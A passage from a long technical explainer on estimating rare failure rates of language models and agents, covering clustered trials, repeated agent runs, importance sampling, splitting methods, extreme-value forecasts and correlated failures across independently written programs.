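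An evaluator who has earlier results can use them to correct for clustering. Qiu estimated ρ for the templates from 15 other questions and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. The alternative, estimating the clustering from the test itself by resampling whole groups, gave 85% coverage with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. It gave 0% with one repository, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

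All these correlations describe common errors, but rare failures can be strongly clustered even when ρ is small. If a template fails on one variant in 1,000, and 86% of those failures occur at just one of 15 values, as in the sugar problem, the correlation between variants that share a value is only about 0.01. But if an evaluator picked a few values at random and ran 1,000 variants of each, the design effect would be about 11. A ρ of 0.037 for ordinary software errors therefore does not guarantee that rare failures can be treated as independent.

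### Repeated runs of AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how often AI agents get the same result when they repeat a task. The Princeton team first tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the paper's final version covers 15, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench, whose answers other researchers had verified.

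The team measures outcome consistency for a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier reported a range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, but their original formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. They corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out.

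Rabanser and colleagues call this consistency low, which is fair from the point of view of a company that wants an agent to handle the same request the same way every day. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Rewording the instructions also changed the accuracy of some models considerably, though most models handled simulated server faults well.

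The same scores are high, however, for someone counting independent trials. The agent at the top of the tracker succeeds in 74.6% of runs and has a consistency of 0.83. If it had the same 74.6% chance on every task, its average consistency over five runs would be about 0.39. It must therefore nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on most tasks. The implied correlation between runs of a task is roughly 0.7, so five runs of one task provide roughly as much evidence about new tasks as 1.3 independent runs. These estimates are rough because the tracker combines the two benchmarks.

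A perfectly consistent agent is easier for customers to rely on, but running it again on the same task provides no new information. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts two agents with the same accuracy, one that fails on a fixed set of tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. The first is easier to fix because its developers can find those tasks and work on them, but its failure rate is harder to estimate from repeated runs.

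The consistency scores reflect variation from sampling, rounding and changes in the outside world. The team set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models had no such setting and used their defaults. GAIA agents also browse live websites, which may change between runs.

Five runs per task also provide very little information about rare failures. A task that fails in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of passing all five and getting a perfect consistency score. The researchers used a model judge to check for violations such as wrong refunds or unauthorized changes to a booking, and severe ones were rare. But there were only 130 trials, five for each of 26 customer-service tasks. If none of them had a severe violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe violations would be 2.3% for those tasks and about 11% for new tasks of the same kind.

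### Why success rises as a power law

The spread of risk between prompts also explains how results change when evaluators run each prompt many more times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a set of real software bugs, one model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

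Across several benchmarks, the results roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts k:

−ln(share solved) ≈ a/k^b,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once most problems are solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. If b is 0.5 and 10% of the problems are unsolved after 100 attempts, about 1% will be unsolved after 10,000.

This is far slower than it would be for independent attempts at a single problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If a problem had a 10% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts, its chance of remaining unsolved after 10,000 would be 0.1^100, or 1 in 10^100.

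In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found that each problem's chance of remaining unsolved fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only when the problems are averaged, and it comes from the spread in their success rates.

An example with two prompts shows how averaging changes the curve. Suppose one prompt fails in 10% of runs and another in 0.1%, so the average failure rate is 5.05%. For each prompt, the table gives the chance of seeing no failure in k runs. It also gives the average of these two chances and the chance for a single prompt with a failure rate of 5.05%.

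| Runs (k) | 10% prompt | 0.1% prompt | Average of the two | Single prompt at 5.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 37% | 18% | almost 0 |

After one run the last two columns agree, but after 100 runs they differ by a factor of about 80. By then the riskier prompt has almost certainly failed, and the average depends almost entirely on the safer one.

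With only two prompts, the average drops quickly to about 50%, stays near there for a while and then drops again. With many prompts and a wide range of failure rates, these steps blend into a smooth curve. After k runs, the prompts that have not yet failed are mostly those with rates below about 1/k. If the share of prompts with rates below a small value r is proportional to r^b, the share without a failure follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^b.

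The same result follows from an integral. If the density of rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k the average of (1 − p)^k is proportional to

∫ p^(b−1)(1 − p)^k dp ≈ Γ(b)/k^b,

where Γ(b) is a constant for a given b. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the exact average is 1/(k + 1). This is the formula that gave the chance of a clean run under a uniform prior, because averaging over prompts and averaging over an evaluator's uncertainty involve the same calculation.

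Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the exponent b from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, which took far fewer attempts than fitting the curve directly would. But this forecast depends on how many prompts have very low rates, and those rates are the hardest to measure. With 100 runs per prompt, an evaluator can hardly tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. The share of prompts with at least one failure will keep rising with further runs if many of the apparently safe prompts have rates near 1 in 10,000, but it will level off if their rates are zero.

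Most of this evidence concerns solving problems, but the 2025 analysis also covered attempts to make models produce harmful outputs. The negative logarithm of the success rate again fell roughly as a power law. Each attempt altered the request, for example by randomly changing its capitalization, so p was an average over many versions of a request rather than the rate on one fixed prompt. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested were closer to ordinary use, and failure rates varied so widely between them that a few hundred runs of one wording give very little information about the failure rate of another.

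## Methods for failures too rare to count directly

Even for a single prompt, counting failures becomes impractical once they are rare enough. At a rate of one in a million, an estimate with a 10% relative standard error takes around 100 million trials. Most alternatives infer the rare rate from failures that are easier to observe, such as those of a less safe model or milder versions of the same failure. These methods can need far fewer trials, but their error bars depend on assumptions that the trials often can't test.

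### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from a second model that fails more often, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces the output y on a given prompt, and q(y) the probability that the sampling model does. The original model's failure rate μ is the sum of p(y) over all failing outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives

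μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)], summed over failing outputs y.

To estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, the evaluator draws n outputs from the sampling model, adds up the weights w = p(y)/q(y) of the failures, and divides by n. Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of output y under the original model and the sampling model. The estimate is correct on average as long as the sampling model can produce every failing output that the original can.

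Suppose a legal chatbot sometimes cites sources that don't exist. On one prompt, it invents a court case in 5 trials out of 100,000 and a newspaper article in another 5, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A less safe variant does each in 5% of trials, so every failure has a weight of 0.00005/0.05 = 0.001. In 500 draws from the variant, the evaluator should see about 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 draws from the original chatbot, she would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

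The draws are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the variance of a single score divided by n:

Var = (1/n) × [Σ p(y)²/q(y) − μ²], again summed over failing outputs.

In the example, this gives a relative standard error of 13%. Plain counting would need more than half a million trials to do as well.

Importance sampling is as easy to split across workers as plain counting. Each worker returns its number of draws, the sum of its weights and the sum of their squares, and the evaluator adds these up. But she needs the exact probability of each output under both models, which companies rarely provide for commercial systems.

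### When one weight outweighs all the others

The result is much worse if the variant favours one kind of failure. Suppose it invents court cases in 9.99% of trials and newspaper articles in 0.01%. It still fails 10% of the time, but an invented court case now has a weight of about 0.0005 and an invented article has a weight of 0.5.

With 500 draws, the evaluator has about a 95% chance of seeing no invented articles. In that case, she counts about 50 court cases and estimates a rate of 5 in 100,000, which is half the true rate. If one invented article appears, it adds 0.5/500, or 1 in 1,000, to her estimate, making it about ten times too high.

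| | Even variant | Uneven variant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 500 draws | 50 | 50 |
| Weight of an invented court case | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Weight of an invented article | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Relative standard error | 13% | 224% |
| Plain trials with the same error | 556,000 | 2,000 |

A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size of the weights, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of failures if all the weights are equal. With 50 court cases and one article, it is 1.1, even though all 500 draws were independent. Without the article it would be 50, so the measure looks best in the evaluations that have missed half of the failure rate.

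Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If the sampling model fails at rate r, the relative variance is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how unevenly the model amplifies different failures and is zero if it amplifies them all equally. For the uneven variant, the first term in the brackets is 9 and the second is about 2,492. Making the variant fail more often would hardly help unless it also failed more evenly. As Yang and colleagues point out, the weights that an evaluator has observed can't show whether the sampling model covers failures that she hasn't observed.

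Weights vary more for longer outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its tokens. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently at each token with a standard deviation of about 0.1, then over 400 tokens the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √400 = 2. If the weights follow a lognormal distribution, the effective sample size is about e^(−4), or 1.8%, of the number of failures, so a thousand failures would count as about 18 equally weighted ones.

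A perfect sampling model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But building this model requires already knowing μ, so evaluators look for the closest available approximation.

### Choosing a sampling model with the cross-entropy method

Many candidates may be available, some close to the original model and others much less safe. To choose one by the cross-entropy method, the evaluator first takes a preliminary set of draws from a mixture of candidates. She keeps the failures and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture. She then picks the candidate that gives these failures the highest weighted average log probability. In theory, this candidate is the closest to the perfect sampling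 model in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

For the legal chatbot, suppose the evaluator is choosing between the uneven variant and a third model that invents court cases and articles in 3% of trials each. Invented court cases and invented articles each make up half of the original model's failures, so the uneven variant's score is the average of ln 0.0999 and ln 0.0001, which is −5.8. The third model scores ln 0.03, or −3.5, so the evaluator chooses it even though it fails less often than the uneven variant. With 500 draws, the third model gives a relative standard error of 18%.

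If the preliminary draws contain no invented articles, only court cases contribute to the score, and the cross-entropy method selects the uneven variant, which scores −2.3. The method can therefore balance only the kinds of failure that have already appeared in those draws.

### Estimates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests and five models mentioned earlier. The other three models, like Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, had given a harmful output on a far larger share of requests with 10,000 plain samples than with one greedy output. The share rose from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer, since Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but on more after about 1,000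 samples per request.

For importance sampling, the team drew outputs from a less safe variant of each model. They chose the variant by running the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 outputs from it for every request to estimate that request's failure rate. The estimates mostly agreed with the counts from 10,000 plain samples. The team reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

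The evidence is good for rates well above 1 in 10,000 but limited near it. At that true rate, 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The team left out requests with no failures. The remaining requests at that rate would average 1.6 failures, so even a perfect method would seem to underestimate the rate. Some of the published estimates are far too small to check. For one request, the estimated rate is 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

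Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion weights. For one family of events, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting, including the computation needed to prepare the sampling model. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is a large error, but plain counting with 128 draws would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

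Yang and colleagues also tested the method that Dorman, Gillman and colleagues had used to measure unusual readability scores in stories by a small model. The method starts from existing outputs and makes a series of small changes that favour extreme scores. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reaching isolated kinds of output through small changes.

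Importance sampling can also give wrong estimates if the definition of a failure changes after the samples are drawn. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generated stories with a small model and counted a toxicity score of 5 as the threshold for failure. The method of Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rate to within about 3%. Lowering the threshold to 3 and reusing the same outputs gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because the sampling model had been aimed at the most toxic stories and rarely produced milder ones. Evaluators who revise their judge may need to draw new samples.

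### Reaching a failure in likelier steps

Splitting doesn't need a less safe model. It expresses a rare event as a series of more common ones, each of which includes the next. If F₁ is a mild version of the failure, F₂ a worse one and F₃ the failure itself, then

P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂).

If each of three factors is 10%, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but the evaluator never has to estimate a probability below 10%. She can choose the thresholds as she goes, for instance by setting each one so that the worst tenth of the current trials exceed it.

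*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that applies splitting to prompts. A program turns 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. The model under test answers with greedy decoding, so apart from rounding noise, the output depends only on the prompt. The team studied two failures: outputs of at least 20,000 tokens, and outputs made up almost entirely of repeated phrases.

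The program first runs 1,000 independent prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe results. It makes small random changes to the numbers that generate each of these prompts and runs the new versions. If a new prompt's result is above the severity threshold, the program moves on to that prompt, and otherwise it counts the old one again. This takes 900 further runs and produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, all above the threshold. The program then raises the threshold and repeats the process.

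For Qwen3-14B, the threshold for the worst tenth of the first set of prompts was a repetition score of 0.382, and the next two thresholds were 0.566 and 0.646. Among the 1,000 prompts above 0.646, 410 reached the target of 0.99. The estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 4.1 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. The same number of plain runs would have contained one or two failures.

The target quantity is the failure rate over these randomly generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say it does not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. The rate can change greatly with the program that generates the prompts. The estimated rate of repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0% with one generator and 0.09% with another. A single generator can still be used to compare models. On one set of prompts, the rate of very long outputs ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

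The method needs only prompts and responses, so the team could also apply it to commercial models. At its high reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced very long outputs at an estimated rate of 0.034%, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.4. These models used their providers' default sampling instead of greedy decoding, so their failure rates depend on random outputs as well as random prompts.

Splitting compensates for the lack of observed failures by assuming that milder cases lead towards severe ones. This is reasonable for length and repetition, since both have a natural scale. It is harder to justify for a failure like an agent deleting important data, which Yang and colleagues note is easy to define but may have no natural measure of progress towards it. If trials that are about to fail look like any others, splitting cannot select them.

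### Copying promising partial outputs

Splitting can also work while the model is still writing an output. In the weighted ensemble method, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics simulations, many copies of a model begin answering the same prompt. At several checkpoints, the program groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then makes more copies of those in the groups that seem more likely to fail, discards some of the others, and adjusts the outputs' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

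Suppose there are 1,000 partial outputs, of which 10 look more likely than the rest to fail. The program replaces those 10 with 500 copies and keeps 500 of the other 990. The 10 had 1% of the total weight, so each copy gets a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If 50 of the copies fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 1 in 1,000.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program forms the groups, because the copies' weights always make up for the copying and all the tokens come from the original model. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier. The method estimates the failure rate on one prompt, and it relies on the partial outputs containing some early sign of failure.

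Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also copies partial outputs, but it uses a learned function to predict how each one will turn out and to influence which tokens the program picks. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied the method to language models, and an August 2026 preprint by four of the weighted-ensemble researchers, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, combines it with adaptive levels. Yang and colleagues point out that when the only signal is whether a failure occurred, training such a function requires examples of failures, which may be too rare to find.

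### Error bars for copied paths

The 500 copies in the weighted-ensemble example descend from 10 partial outputs, so the 50 failures are not independent. All 50 might come from one partial output, and if that output had developed differently before the checkpoint, the estimate might have been zero.

Two continuations of the same partial output are independent given their shared beginning. They are correlated when used to estimate the overall failure rate, because the beginning is itself random. Their covariance is the variance of the failure probability across possible beginnings, just as the covariance of trials that share a random prompt is the variance across possible prompts.

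RARETRAP has a similar problem, because neighbouring prompts in a chain are similar and sometimes identical. For the Qwen3-14B estimate, 1,000 independent prompts at every level would have given a relative standard error of 17%, the same as about 86,000 plain trials. But after the first level, the 1,000 prompts form 100 chains of ten. If the ten prompts in a chain gave no more information than one, the design effect would be 10 and the relative standard error would rise to 45%, the same as about 12,000 plain trials. The error could be even larger, because different chains may descend from the same prompt in the first set.

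The simplest solution is to repeat the whole procedure with fresh random numbers. Separate runs are independent, so if R runs give estimates with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√R. Eshra and colleagues made five independent runs in each of four settings and compared them with plain counting. In every setting, the average of the five runs was inside the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the plain count. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

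Liu and colleagues ran each of several methods 40 times on a prompt for a children's story. Each run generated 14,336 stories, and a classifier judged which were toxic. A plain count had found 13 toxic stories in about a million, a rate of 12.4 per million. The table gives rates per million, and its row for plain counting was calculated from the binomial formula. The last column divides the variance of plain counting by each method's variance, so a value above 1 means that the method was more precise than plain counting for the same number of stories.

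| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Precision relative to plain counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 12.4 | 29.4 | 1.0 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 0.5 |
| Importance sampling as in Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by toxicity score | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 |
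| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 |

Only the weighted ensemble with good grouping beat plain counting, and only by a factor of about two. It formed groups using the model's internal activity early on and the toxicity score later. The researchers tried many groupings for their own method, so the best result probably overstates its advantage somewhat. Even so, a single run had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. The average of 40 runs was within about 4% of the plain count, but its standard error was 25%, so the close agreement was partly luck.

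The effective sample size of the weights did not predict which methods worked. It was highest for the random groups, at 4,085, and about 750 for the best grouping. The usual formula uses only the weights, so it counts a hundred equally weighted copies of one partial output as a hundred separate observations.

Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong. With the uneven legal chatbot, there is a 78% chance that none of five separate 500-draw evaluations contains an invented article. All five estimates would then be close to 5 in 100,000, and the small spread between them would make them look very precise. Comparing repeated runs measures the error from random draws, but it won't reveal a kind of failure that every run is likely to miss.

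### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Another approach uses a less safe variant without calculating importance weights. At each step, a program takes a weighted average of the scores that the original model and the variant give to every possible next token. Failures become rarer as the original model's share of the average grows. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are still common, plots its logarithm against the original model's share, fits a straight line to the results, and extends it to a share of 100%.

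For example, if the failure rate is 10% when the original model has a 40% share and 1% when it has a 60% share, the line reaches 1 in 10,000 at 100%. The runs at each mixture need to be independent, and in place of observed failures at 100%, the method relies on the assumption that the line stays straight. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. If the evaluator saw two failures in 100 runs at the second mixture instead of one, she would measure 2% instead of 1%, and her final estimate would be eight times too high.

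Logit path extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs in a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. The task was to take harmful requests that had produced no failures in 100 runs and separate those that failed at least once in 100,000 runs from those that never did. The score depends only on how the method ranks the requests, so it would be the same if every predicted rate were 100 times too high. The result therefore supports using the method to find prompts that deserve more testing, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates are accurate.

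The two models may also fail in different ways. Suppose the original model invents court cases once in a million trials and newspaper articles ten times in a million, while the variant invents court cases half the time and articles almost never. As the original model's share falls, court cases soon account for nearly all the failures. Extending a line through those measurements back to the original model might give its rate for court cases, 1 per million, but miss the invented articles, which bring its total failure rate to 11 per million. Importance sampling with this variant has the same weakness, although the evaluator might notice the problem from an occasional huge weight.

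### Recombining the internal states of small models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They estimated the probability that a random prompt would make a particular token the model's most probable next token. As in RARETRAP's tests of open models, only the prompts were random. They used small transformer language models so that they could find the true probabilities by brute force.

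One approach is importance sampling over prompts, which searches for prompts that favour a chosen token and then corrects for the search. Another, which the slides *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* call Quadratic Logit Decomposition, does not require finding any failures. The evaluator records the model's internal state on n prompts and splits each state into two parts. She then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations (a million for a thousand prompts) would produce the token.

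Those million combinations give less information than a million independent trials would, because each part appears in a thousand of them. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, each part is unusual on one prompt in 1,000, and the two are independent. The true rate is then 1 in a million, and the combinations give about as much information as 330,000 independent trials, still far more than 1,000 plain trials would. But if the parts were always unusual on the same prompts, the true rate would be 1 in 1,000, and if they were never unusual together, it would be zero. The method would estimate about 1 in a million in all three cases.

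In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling performed best overall. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over prompts often found no suitable prompt and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, because its preparatory step makes the two parts uncorrelated but not independent. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton had also adjusted its estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system wouldn't have.

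Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the internal states, using a fitted distribution of possible states in place of the independence assumption. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method was more accurate than recombination on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could score better because its errors were usually overestimates. An evaluator mainly worried about missing a serious danger might reasonably prefer recombination despite its bias.

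### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A company might care less about the average failure rate than about the riskiest prompt that its users will ever send. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts with a failure rate of at most τ. If users send n independent prompts from the same population, the chance that at least one has a failure rate above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of prompts have a failure rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one of them.

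Angell and colleagues tested such forecasts on 309 harmful requests, each with 25 rewordings. They estimated a failure rate for each of the 7,725 rewordings, chose 30% of them at random, and used those to predict the highest rates among the other 70%. The predictions were close. However, the random split almost guaranteed that every request had rewordings in both groups, since the chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request fell into the second group is about 1 in 7,500. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

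The formula is also unreliable for failure rates higher than any in the test. If none of 2,318 randomly chosen prompts has a failure rate above τ, the observed share above τ is zero, so the formula predicts that no future prompt will exceed τ. But by the rule of three, the true share could be as high as 0.13%, in which case 5,408 new prompts would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one above τ.

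Evaluators can use extreme-value theory to estimate the rates of failures too rare to count directly. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. For many kinds of distribution, the largest values follow one of a few simple patterns, so an evaluator can fit a curve to the riskiest prompts in a test and extend it. Erik Jones and colleagues applied this approach to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). According to Liu and colleagues, the method estimates the probability of a rare behaviour separately for many prompts, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to the more extreme prompts that would appear in wider use.

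The forecast depends on the few riskiest prompts. Suppose the highest failure rate grows in proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, so a thousand times as many prompts would raise it about 32-fold. If the evaluator estimates this growth from the ten riskiest prompts, a standard method gives an exponent of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.16. Changing the exponent by one standard error changes the forecast to an 11-fold or a 94-fold increase. The prompts also have to be independent draws from the population of prompts that users will send. If the top ten all reword one request, they provide hardly more information than a single prompt, and the true uncertainty is much greater than the standard error indicates.

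Estimating each prompt's failure rate is itself a rare-event problem. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful output instead of repeated sampling, which, according to Angell and colleagues, they considered too computationally demanding. This probability is quick to calculate but can be far below the total probability of all the harmful outputs the model might give. A forecast based on it can still show how quickly the risk grows with the number of prompts if the gap between the two probabilities is similar for ordinary prompts and the riskiest ones.

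## Comparisons of failures across different models

The evidence so far mostly concerns one model at a time. An evaluator could instead test several models with different weights, and a company could run several and let them vote or check each other. If two models each failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and their failures were independent, both would fail on only 1 in a million prompts. Engineers hoped for similar independence in ordinary software in the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output.

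### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea in 1986. Students at universities in Virginia and California separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

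Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight versions failed at once. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

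Voting still helped, but less than it would have if failures had been independent. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 40 per million for groups of three versions with majority voting. Independent failures would have given about 1 per million. Failure rates also varied a lot between groups. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

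Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment's programming process as casual and its testing as inadequate, and said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The main experiment the critics cited had counted identical faults in the programs, but there was no evidence that it had tested whether failures were independent. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later collected the same type of data from 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

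Knight and Leveson agreed that students are not professional programmers, and they claimed only that independence had failed for this one program.

### The Eckhardt-Lee model

A theoretical paper had already shown why keeping programmers apart doesn't guarantee independence. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that might have been written. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. For a given x, two separately drawn programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Over random inputs, the probability that both fail is therefore

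E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. The algebra is the same as for two draws that share a random prompt, but here the two trials use different programs.

Suppose 1% of prompts are hard, a randomly chosen model has a 10% chance of failing on each hard prompt, and no model fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Two models both fail on 1 in 10,000 prompts (0.01 × 0.1²), which is 100 times the rate under independence. Three models all fail on 1 in 100,000 prompts, compared with 1 in a billion under independence.

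Running the same prompts on more models, like drawing repeatedly from one model, can't remove the error caused by the choice of prompts. With K random prompts, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is at least Var(θ)/K.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population. If two companies' models have different difficulty functions, θ₁ and θ₂, the second term becomes the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂. The covariance could be zero, or negative if the prompts that are hard for one company's models are easy for the other's. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

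### Programs written by AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

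Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, more than the average for a single program. The voting results are almost exactly what would occur if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 420 or so inputs. A group would then fail on all of those inputs if it contained at least two of the 18, and on none otherwise.

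In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs from different models with programs from one model, using twelve models and 224 problems. They calculated how much majority voting would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of that improvement overall, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Their calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so the shortfall includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

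### Different measures of shared errors

Studies of question answering by language models measure shared errors in several ways, so their numbers are not directly comparable. For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets ten wrong. They are both wrong on four questions, and on three of those they give the same wrong answer.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates how often two models fail on the same question from how often they then give the same wrong answer. In this example, both models failed on four of the 16 questions that at least one got wrong (25%), and they gave the same wrong answer on three of those four (75%). A third measure, the correlation between the two models' errors, is 0.33.

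When counting failures, whether both models fail matters more than whether they fail in the same way. If one model invents a court case and another invents a newspaper article, both have failed. Identical wrong answers matter more when answers are combined by voting, because a wrong answer needs several votes to win.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). Pairs of models agreed on 42% of their joint errors on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong options. Some wrong options are easier to mistake for the right one than others, which could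 raise agreement above these baselines even if the models had no other connection.

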